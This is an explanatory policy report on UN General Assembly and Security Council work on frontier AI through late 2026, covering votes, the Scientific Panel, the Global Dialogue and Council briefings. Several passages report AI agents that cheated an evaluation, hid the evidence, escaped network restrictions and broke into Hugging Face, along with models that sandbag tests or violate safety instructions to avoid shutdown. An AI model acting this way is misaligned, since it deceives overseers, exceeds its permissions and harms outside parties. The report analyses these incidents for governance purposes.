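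Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue. Many of the 57 states had helped to create the Panel and would rather leave its terms alone, so the result doesn't mean that the 57 have turned against it.

A proposed UN AI fund might help with Zambia's problem, depending on its terms. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, said in July 2026 that the fund was part of the UN's wider reform programme and would pass to the 81st session. She told reporters that the fund was meant to help technology narrow the digital divide and that it was too early to discuss figures, Donmez reports. The Assembly does not appear to have created the fund as of late November. If it does, the money could pay for computing power, or for regulators who can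 judge a company's safety claims. Spending on regulators would matter more for frontier safety, but the fund's public description includes no such commitment.

### How the American position changed

In under three years, the United States went from leading the Assembly's work on AI to voting against most of it. The table lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Text | Result | United States |
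|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Led it |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, capacity-building | No vote | Supported it |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| November 2024 | Military AI, in committee | 165–2–6 | Did not oppose or abstain |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, Panel and Dialogue | No vote | Did not force a vote |
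| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Against |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117–2–2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Against |

The change of president in January 2025 explains much of this. Donald Trump's administration wants to speed up AI development and objects to international bodies setting terms for it. In February 2026 the administration asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members, which the Assembly could otherwise have approved by consensus. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial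 intelligence* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia.

Trump had been in office for seven months when the Assembly created the Panel, yet his government let resolution 79/325 pass. Perhaps its policy hardened afterwards, or perhaps it didn't think the resolution was worth opposing until the Panel had named members and a budget. Resolution 78/265, which the United States largely drafted, left regulation to national governments, so American support for it in 2024 was not an offer to accept UN control. The United States has since dropped its support for shared principles and UN discussion, neither of which would have bound it.

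The November 2026 vote is weaker evidence of the shift than the February one. An earlier American government might well have opposed a Russian text on monopolies too, and this time most American allies also opposed it.

American opposition did not stop the Panel, because no country has a veto in the Assembly. But it can limit what the Panel finds out. Most leading frontier developers are American, and their government has said publicly that the UN should not govern AI. A company that doesn't want to share its test results can cite that position.

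### What the Assembly gives up for consensus

The civilian texts do not define dangerous capabilities, set a deadline for reporting incidents or specify a test that models must pass. The Bletchley Declaration, the statement of a summit on AI safety in Britain, is evidence against blaming the United States and China, the two main AI powers, for these omissions. Both joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the declaration in November 2023, four months before resolution 78/265. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which was more alarming language than the Assembly went on to adopt.

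This is partly because many of the other governments want something else. After the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. It said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still insisted on capacity-building and a real part in decisions, according to the United Nations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, found a similar pattern in the speeches at the first Global Dialogue. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights, which the Group of 77's statement did not mention. Access to AI was the theme governments had in common. Speakers said very little about where states should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security.

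A stronger text can lose votes. The nuclear resolution called for a particular kind of human control and got 118 votes, none of them from the states whose weapons it covered. The military resolution adopted the same day offered informal meetings and got 167. Governments also care about who wrote a text and whether it reopens an earlier bargain, which is why the Russian draft got only 79 votes even though it, too, binds no company.

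Defenders of consensus texts don't usually claim that the texts control anybody. Denmark, speaking for the European Union in August 2025, said that the agreement on the Panel and the Dialogue showed that the UN was still relevant, and that the two would build "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". This is a claim about information and norms, the lower degrees of direction, and there is some evidence for the part about norms. The American-led resolution of 2024 said that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Russia's 2026 draft uses almost the same words, even though Russia and the United States now agree on very little about AI.

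Campaigners and smaller states can quote the shared wording, and negotiators do not have to start again each time. But repeated wording is poor evidence of changed conduct, since a government can repeat a phrase without changing what it does. No frontier developer appears to have said that any of these resolutions changed how it tests or releases models.

At the opening of the Global Dialogue, Baerbock, who presided over the Assembly until September 2026, urged governments and companies to act to protect children without waiting for all of the Assembly's members to agree. She said that groups of countries could shape AI governance before a global framework existed, as coalitions had already done on climate change and human rights.

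## What have the Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue achieved?

The General Assembly designed the Scientific Panel to gather evidence on AI and the Global Dialogue for governments to discuss that evidence once a year. By late November 2026, the Panel had published one report and one brief, and the Dialogue had met once, for two days.

### Forty experts and a narrow mandate

The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 candidates. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computing), and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

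The United States forced a vote on the appointments, and 72 states didn't take part, so only about three-fifths of the UN's members are on record as supporting the Panel. The two American members kept their places because Panel members don't represent their governments.

UN News (2026) describes the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, so "dictate", the word an American diplomat used in objecting, is a poor description of what it can do. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, it may report that outside testers can't examine a developer's models properly, but it may not tell the US Congress to pass a law giving them access.

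The Panel has trouble staying within that limit. In the same report, it calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and says that rules on liability and incident reporting "need to account for" who controls an agent. A government that opposes such rules could fairly call this advice. So the American objection has some merit. Findings from a respected panel can turn into expectations, which other governments may then write into law. Many of the Panel's supporters presumably hope for this.

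### How it differs from the climate panel

In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN proposed a scientific body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The IPCC assesses published climate research for governments. The Assembly adopted regular assessments by scientists but left out most of the role governments play in the IPCC.

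The IPCC's member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate many of the authors. The authors write the full report, but governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors attend the approval meeting and can refuse wording that contradicts the science, but governments can still leave out accurate findings. When they approved the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, they removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group, because some governments feared that others would use the figures against them in treaty negotiations.

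Governments cannot block wording in the AI Panel's reports the way they can in an IPCC summary. The Panel had "full discretion" over what went into its first report, which represents a broad consensus among the members, though none of them has to endorse every point. It published the finding that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Under the IPCC's procedure, American delegates could have asked for something milder in the summary, perhaps that safety "partly depends on voluntary measures", and held out until the others gave in.

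The Panel can also work quickly. Its brief on the July attack on Hugging Face came out about two months later, whereas an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years.

The drawback of this design is that no government has endorsed the Panel's findings. A minister whose delegation approved a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of some professors. But government approval doesn't guarantee lasting support, since the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the IPCC. For frontier AI, the Panel's design is probably better for now. Line-by-line approval would let the American and Chinese governments block any sentence about their own companies. It would also delay publication, and a finding about AI agents can be out of date within months.

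The more serious difference between the two panels is how much scientists can observe without a company's permission. Climate scientists can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide themselves, but much of what researchers would want to know about a frontier model, such as how it behaved in failed tests, exists only on the developer's computers.

### What the Panel reported in July

The Panel published its Preliminary Report a few days before the Dialogue. The report's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

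The Scientific Panel gives several reasons why tests of AI models are becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a still more capable one. Some models may also recognise a test and could then hide what they can do. If a model did badly on purpose in a test of dangerous biological skills, a regulator who saw only the low score would conclude that the model was safe.

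The Panel goes well beyond the Assembly's resolutions on loss of control. It reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

Other figures in the report show how few actors make the decisions. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. The Panel also cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

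Specialists will already have known most of this. The report's charts of AI progress, for example, draw on data from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that measure what AI systems can do. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the report's true value lies in how quickly experts from different countries agreed on core issues. This is a fair defence, because two Chinese members, two Americans and a Russian worked on the report, so officials in Beijing and Washington can cite the same passage about loss of control without relying on the other side's experts.

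But a shared account of the danger is useful only if governments act on it. Guterres told them at the launch not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

### The September brief and its critics

On 21 September, the day before the Assembly's general debate began, the Panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The brief covered misalignment in more detail than the July report had. An AI system is misaligned when its actions work towards a goal that conflicts with what people intended.

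Making an AI system more competent often reduces its random mistakes, but it can also make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's view that the OpenAI agents are a documented example of this. Their goal, which nobody had assigned them, was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, and escaping from the test environment was a step towards it.

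The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises how, between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it noted that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

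In the brief, the Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, but it made no recommendations and left governments to choose. It also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A reader will take this as an argument for sharing incident reports across borders, although the Panel did not propose it.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel blamed the model for a company's failure. They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI's setup, which gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. They would start from corporate liability, which they think already gives governments enough reason to act without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe.

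The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did address the company's part. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It also discusses civil liability, along with the difficulty of proving what caused the harm and deciding what counts as reasonable care. So the dispute is mostly about emphasis. The critics' request is awkward under the Panel's mandate, because declaring that liability law is the answer would come close to recommending a policy.

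Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the Panel's language is stronger. The Panel explained that words such as "try" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and didn't imply a humanlike mind. But it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit their group, which reads like a claim about motives. The text an agent produces while working may not reveal why it acted as it did.

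The agents broke into Hugging Face, however one describes their reasons. A regulator would want to know both why OpenAI's containment failed and why its training produced agents that looked for a way out, since a company can be negligent and also have a misaligned model.

### What developers don't publish

The brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. METR was independent of OpenAI but presumably needed its cooperation to study the agents' internal records, which were on OpenAI's systems. The Panel can't demand such records. In July it had described governments as having the same problem, because their experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

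The dates show how much the Panel can miss. OpenAI later said that its agents were getting around restrictions at some point between May and July. When the Panel presented its first report to governments in Geneva on 6 July, OpenAI had not disclosed anything and may not have understood what was happening. The public learned of the attack later that month.

This incident was also easier to detect than most because it had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which could see the break-in and disclose it publicly. If an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own network and the company deals with it quietly, outsiders may never learn of it. The Panel therefore works from a skewed sample of incidents that hurt an outsider or that a company chose to reveal.

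A developer that publishes a frank account of a failure may become the subject of a UN brief just before the year's largest gathering of world leaders, while a rival that keeps quiet won't. This gives developers a reason not to disclose failures, though nobody has shown that it has discouraged a disclosure so far. A legal duty to report would remove much of the advantage of silence. The Panel mentions that the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents, but the Panel would learn of those reports only if the authorities shared or published them.

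Even without new powers, the Panel could ask developers for particular test results and publish a list of who replied. This would put mild pressure on developers to reply and give governments a better idea of how much of the evidence is missing.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and most of the world's governments attended, though counts differ. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* later gave lower figures of over 3,000 participants and 163 countries, and counted more than 60 ministers. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gives 163 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered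 but didn't come.

Participants in the Dialogue had little time to talk to each other, as the format was mostly for prepared statements. On the first morning, the Panel had an hour to present its report, governments had two hours for a plenary session and other participants had one hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the afternoon, the discussions on AI's opportunities and on the divide between countries ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The Dialogue did include a 90-minute moderated exchange before the closing ceremony, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

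Participants had also sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, which are better evidence of what different groups wanted. Only governments put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first.

That contrast should be treated with caution. The submission by CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an alliance of technology companies and campaign groups, shows that the consultation form listed seven themes and asked respondents to explain their choice in up to 300 words (CCG and GNI, 2026). "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" came first in the list, which may have won it a few extra votes. The phrase is also so broad that someone worried about biased hiring software could choose it as easily as someone worried about an agent that escapes from a test. In addition, people who respond to a UN consultation are not a random sample of any population.

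Capacity-building can also support safety. The Panel suggests that national AI safety institutes are one way to build capacity, and a government with its own testers would rely less on developers' claims. But a government that spent the money on data centres instead would know no more about the safety of frontier models than before.

The statements in Geneva were similar to the submissions. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! found that governments shared an interest in access to AI and said little about a forum for security risks. This is partly because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, though it would cover a civilian AI agent that attacks a hospital. The scholars think access is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver some commitments.

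### What the co-chairs wrote down

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, instead of a negotiated text. A summary has the advantage that no government can block it, but it also commits no government to anything, because none had to accept the wording.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's office for digital technologies, sets out four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

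- AI holds great promise for development, as long as people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access.
- Differences in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, and protect children in particular.
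- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring people together.

These four points barely mention safety. The first refers to risk in half a clause, and none mentions frontier models, loss of control, independent testing or incident reports, although the Panel had raised all of these in its report that week. One of the United Nations' proposed themes for the meeting combined "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with the question of how different countries' rules could fit together. The fourth area of convergence includes the question about rules but leaves out safety. So the list matches the governments' priorities in the written submissions much better than everyone else's.

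The co-chairs may have left safety out because few governments had discussed it in enough detail to have anything to agree on. This is a simpler explanation than disagreement among governments, though that is also possible.

The co-chairs' point about human rights also seems overstated. According to EJIL: Talk!, Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 didn't mention rights in their statements. Leaving rights out of a short speech doesn't show opposition, and all of these governments had let similar wording through the Assembly in 2024. But that means the co-chairs were recording an agreement that already existed on paper, rather than one that emerged in Geneva.

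### A commission for leaders and companies

After the Dialogue, the UN gave companies a more formal role in a separate initiative, the AI for Good Global Commission, launched the same week at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its agency for communications technology. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, presented it with the head of the ITU. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The US and Chinese governments are absent.

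The commission's job is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it can't make rules. It is modeled on a broadband commission that two UN agencies set up in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Many more people might have been offline without it, but its record suggests that a commission with prominent members and voluntary goals can work for a long time without fully achieving its aims.

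Critics objected mainly to who was left out of the UN's commission on AI. In an open letter, some complained that it had no members from civil society or universities. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, also helps to write the UN's scientific assessment of AI as a member of the Scientific Panel. She told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about harm from AI.

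The complaint about industry's influence applies less to the Dialogue. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now said that speakers at the Dialogue had warned of humanitarian risks, while people at the summit spent the week listening to what industry means by "good". Companies did take part in the Dialogue, and a forum meant to influence frontier developers can hardly exclude them. But a seat on a commission is worth more to a company than a speaking slot, because it lasts for years and carries the UN's name. This commission doesn't appear to ask for any safety commitment in return.

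### From Geneva to New York

Deliberation at the first Dialogue was broad but shallow. A piece in EJIL: Talk! remarks that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and that participants need at least some shared understanding of the problem. There is no public sign that any government changed its position in Geneva. The Group of 77 stressed capacity-building when the Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025 and again eleven months later. The United States voted against texts on the Panel before and after the meeting.

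It would be unfair to expect much progress from a single two-day meeting. The Dialogue was the first universal forum on AI governance under an Assembly mandate, and it gave many of the 118 countries outside the main discussions their first chance to hear the evidence and record their concerns. The UN is also hard to replace. Baerbock said at the ITU's summit that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible, but also that "we would never be able to build this again". The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's new universal processes as a place where coalitions of like-minded states and the US–China deal on incidents might eventually be brought together.

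The organisers had promised more than a first conversation, though. Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador presented the Dialogue as a way to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, met civil society groups and companies straight after the meeting. He called the Dialogue a three-phase process ending with the summary and its follow-up, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

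The follow-up so far is mostly administrative. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and in October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. The Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion, and this time its members can include what they learned from the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations has scheduled the Dialogue back to back with a forum on science and technology for development, which will make it easier for development officials to attend and may shift the agenda further towards access. In its announcement, the UN promises an exchange of best practices and work on common approaches, but doesn't name a decision that governments will have to take.

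## What has the Security Council done about frontier AI?

The Security Council has held five formal meetings on AI since July 2023, counting one in November 2026 on technology more broadly. It does not appear to have adopted any resolution or presidential statement on AI itself. Unlike the Global Dialogue, the Council could oblige governments to regulate frontier developers, but no member appears to have proposed that it do so.

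| Date | Presidency | Framing | Speakers from science and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks for peace and security | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and the maintenance of peace | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
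| 23 September 2026 | France | Risks of frontier AI | Included Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change | Technology companies, as Latvia announced beforehand |

The timing of these meetings depended on which member held the Council's presidency. The presidency rotates monthly, and the president can pick a subject for a special meeting. AI has no agenda item of its own and no regular reporting cycle, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains. Seventeen months passed between the first meeting and the second.

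Council members also hold Arria-formula meetings, informal sessions that can't adopt anything. One in December 2023 dealt with AI and disinformation. According to the UN's description, Greece, France and South Korea organised another in April 2025 to discuss what practical responses the UN, including the Council, could offer on the responsible use of AI. Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal, partly because the subject is politically sensitive.

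### The first three meetings

The July 2023 meeting covered all kinds of AI, and many members talked about autonomous weapons. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to discussing frontier safety. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he said the world couldn't leave AI development solely to companies, and that governments needed reliable ways to evaluate AI systems to hold companies to account. Yi Zeng told members that AI would carry a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses.

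The two main AI powers had different worries. China said AI shouldn't become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

In December 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Council a much more optimistic account. He said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript. He expected machines to surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but said they would stay under control because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's. He asked governments to harmonise their rules so that they wouldn't hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Meta published such models, so it stood to gain. At the same meeting, Li asked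 for public investment and an international network of research centres.

LeCun was talking about future systems, with guardrails engineers have not yet designed. But OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions only nineteen months later, which makes it harder to share his confidence.

The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired that meeting and said that the United States, as home of the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI developed. He pointed to voluntary safety commitments that the US government had secured from American companies, and to a code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies had built on them. Governments had arranged both outside the UN.

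South Korea's meeting in September 2025 was the first open debate on AI, a format that lets states outside the Council speak. Bengio told the members that scientists still didn't know how to build AI that would always follow instructions. He said that if trends continued, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He thought governments should plan for a loss of control even if its probability was small.

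According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio asked for more research on safe AI and for governments to see and control decisions that companies now make in private. He also asked for work on verification technology, because countries that don't trust one another will need a way to check compliance with any agreement they make. Choi instead wanted smaller models that researchers in more countries could afford to build. These might reduce the concentration of power that Bengio had also warned about, but they would give governments more developers to watch.

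Guterres told the Council at two of these meetings, in 2024 and 2025, that states should agree on binding limits on autonomous weapons by 2026. The November 2026 conference on those weapons agreed only to keep talking.

### One statement, about science in general

According to Security Council Report, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 on scientific developments. The president issues such statements on the Council's behalf once all fifteen members agree, and they carry less weight than resolutions.

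Switzerland wrote the statement, which covers science as a whole. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security*, lists two Lausanne scientists among the briefers, one from a faculty of medicine and one from a faculty of life sciences. Members agreed that scientific advances bring both promise and risk, and committed the Council to considering those advances more systematically. Security Council Report's summary of the statement mentions no requests to AI companies.

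Council members had to negotiate even this. Early drafts appear to have listed areas where the Council would consider scientific advances, including peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention. One member had the list removed, which left a general promise that is hard to check.

In 2021 Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity, but gave up because Council members disagreed over the wording and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the General Assembly's talks. The draft noted, among other things, that existing international law applies to what states do online, which states had already accepted in reports that the Assembly endorsed. A statement on frontier AI would probably be harder to agree on, because governments have less settled language to borrow.

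No text seems to have come from either of the AI meetings held since March 2026.

### The company heads speak, September 2026

France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Scientific Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, which gave ministers recent examples to discuss.

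ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. He and Amodei told Council members that the world's governments had to set some kind of safeguards through the Council, and that AI's power shouldn't end up in one company or country. Both also promoted the technology's benefits.

Amodei gave the Council the more definite list:

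- Governments should agree not to let AI build biological weapons.
- They should work out how to verify what a model is able to do.
- They should set common standards for testing, and for dealing with loss of control and misuse.

The first item is the closest to existing law, because governments could extend the laws resolution 1540 already requires to cover models that help people build such weapons. The second is partly a technical problem, as Bengio had told the Council a year earlier. The third repeats much of what Amodei's colleague Clark said in 2023, when he called for reliable ways to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic was therefore still making the same basic request after three years of Council meetings on AI.

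Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, spoke over a faulty video link. The Council therefore heard from both the developer and the victim of a serious AI incident.

Companies have their own reasons to ask for common rules. A rule that covers every developer puts each at less of a disadvantage than acting alone would, because its rivals must follow it too. Asking also shifts some of the responsibility to governments, and an American company risks little by asking the Security Council, where its own government has a veto. These motives don't make the companies' warnings false, but a request for regulation is weak evidence that a company would support any particular rule once it was drafted.

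### How governments replied

Britain and France sided with the company heads. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments couldn't ignore the warnings "because they are right". He promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. This was the most concrete plan that a government offered at the meeting, and it would take the matter outside the UN, since the G20 is a separate group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

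Barrot compared AI with the atom and said that countries now had to regulate it to get the benefits and avoid the worst. The nuclear precedent suggests that regulation could be slow, since the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear bombs.

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing it or constraining it with a new global governance structure. Instead, he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Less than two years earlier, Blinken had praised "rules of the road" for AI in the same chamber.

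China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also had the United States in mind, though he didn't name it. According to ABC News, he said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and powers that seek "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, as China does and as LeCun had urged at the American meeting in 2024.

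Open-source models make Amodei's third request more urgent and harder to enforce. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs on its own computers, it can switch the model off, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Testing an open-source model therefore helps only if it happens before release.

Russia's known objection is to the Council as the forum for discussing AI. At the September 2025 debate, its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. In October 2026, Russia still had reservations about a broad Council role on AI, according to Elbalad News (2026), an Egyptian outlet.

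### What the September meeting changed

A briefing like this ends without a vote and obliges nobody to act. The members couldn't have used it to obtain OpenAI's internal records or set a testing standard. But a briefing can put claims on the public record. If Anthropic or OpenAI later opposes a law on common testing standards, a legislator can quote what its chief executive told the Council. The meeting also drew a clear public refusal from the US government, so other governments know what opposition they would have to overcome.

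The Council has no regular reporting on AI, so no official has the job of following up and telling members whether any government has acted on Amodei's list.

Very little that happened afterwards can be traced to the meeting. No frontier developer appears to have credited the meeting with changing how it tests or releases models. Any such change would be hard to attribute anyway, because both chief executives were already convinced that AI was dangerous when they went to New York. The US–China deal on incidents had other origins. Miliband announced Britain's G20 plan at the meeting, so his government must have settled on it beforehand.

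The Council's next large debate on technology, on 29 October, was about shipping. Greece held the presidency, and its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, was to chair. According to Elbalad News, Greece circulated a concept note on drones, uncrewed vessels and cyberattacks, in which it warned that cheap technology could let armed groups with few conventional weapons disrupt trade routes. These dangers are real, and some of the systems use AI, but they are a very different problem from whether a company in California can control its own agents.

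### The Informal Expert Group

On 23 October 2026, Latvia and Greece launched an informal expert group of Council members, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart (2026). Eight other Council members joined. Press reports describe the group's subject either as emerging threats or as technology, peace and security. Its first session, chaired by Latvia, was due in November.

The group is meant to study the security effects of new technology and let members share expertise. This could help the Council's smaller delegations, which may have no AI specialist. For instance, if the group invited independent testers to explain the Hugging Face attack, diplomats would be better able to question a company head at the next formal meeting. But the group can't make binding decisions, and five of the fifteen Council members weren't among its founders.

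The idea of an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security predates the September meeting. Security Council Report had recommended one in March, arguing that it would keep members engaged between presidencies. Greece and France had also been looking for practical steps since their informal meeting in April 2025. The September speeches may have helped recruit members or brought the launch forward.

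The group could have trouble continuing after Greece's term on the Council ends in December 2026, about ten weeks after the launch. Latvia's term runs until the end of 2027, but unless another government takes Greece's place, this small country will have to keep the group going alone.

### Latvia's debate and its limit

Latvia's open debate on 24 November was mostly about war and peacemaking. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and recovery among the debate's subjects. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the debate and raised frontier safety himself. The Latvian news site Mixnews (2026) reports that he called for developers to test AI models before making them public, for independent evaluation, and for sharing information about incidents.

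These requests overlap a good deal with Amodei's and with the problems the Scientific Panel had described. A president with no obvious link to the industry is repeating them, which is a small sign that a norm may be forming. The sign is small because Latvia has no major frontier developer and would lose nothing under the rule.

Before the debate, Latvia's ambassador to the UN, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, presented the plans for the month and told reporters that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. She expected AI and other emerging technologies to stay on the Council's agenda.

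This division of work is easy to defend, since every member state has a seat in the Assembly, but it means the rules would only be recommendations. Her statement doesn't commit later presidents, and a severe incident could change members' minds quickly. But for now, even a government that wants pre-release testing isn't asking the Council to require it.

### Is frontier AI a threat to peace?

Supporters of a Council role have the stronger legal argument. The Charter doesn't depend on any particular technology, as Security Council Report notes, and the Council decides for itself what threatens peace. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, though it involved no attacker or weapon. A dangerous AI system that no government controls could qualify by similar reasoning. The Ebola resolution mostly urged states to help and didn't order them to regulate anything, so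 it is a better precedent for declaring a threat than for imposing duties on states.

The Council doesn't have to find a threat before it investigates. Article 34 of the Charter lets it investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to "international friction". An American company's agent inside an Australian government database could meet that test. France's argument about dual-use knowledge goes further, because the Council already deals with biological and chemical weapons, and a model that helps someone make them is hard to separate from that work.

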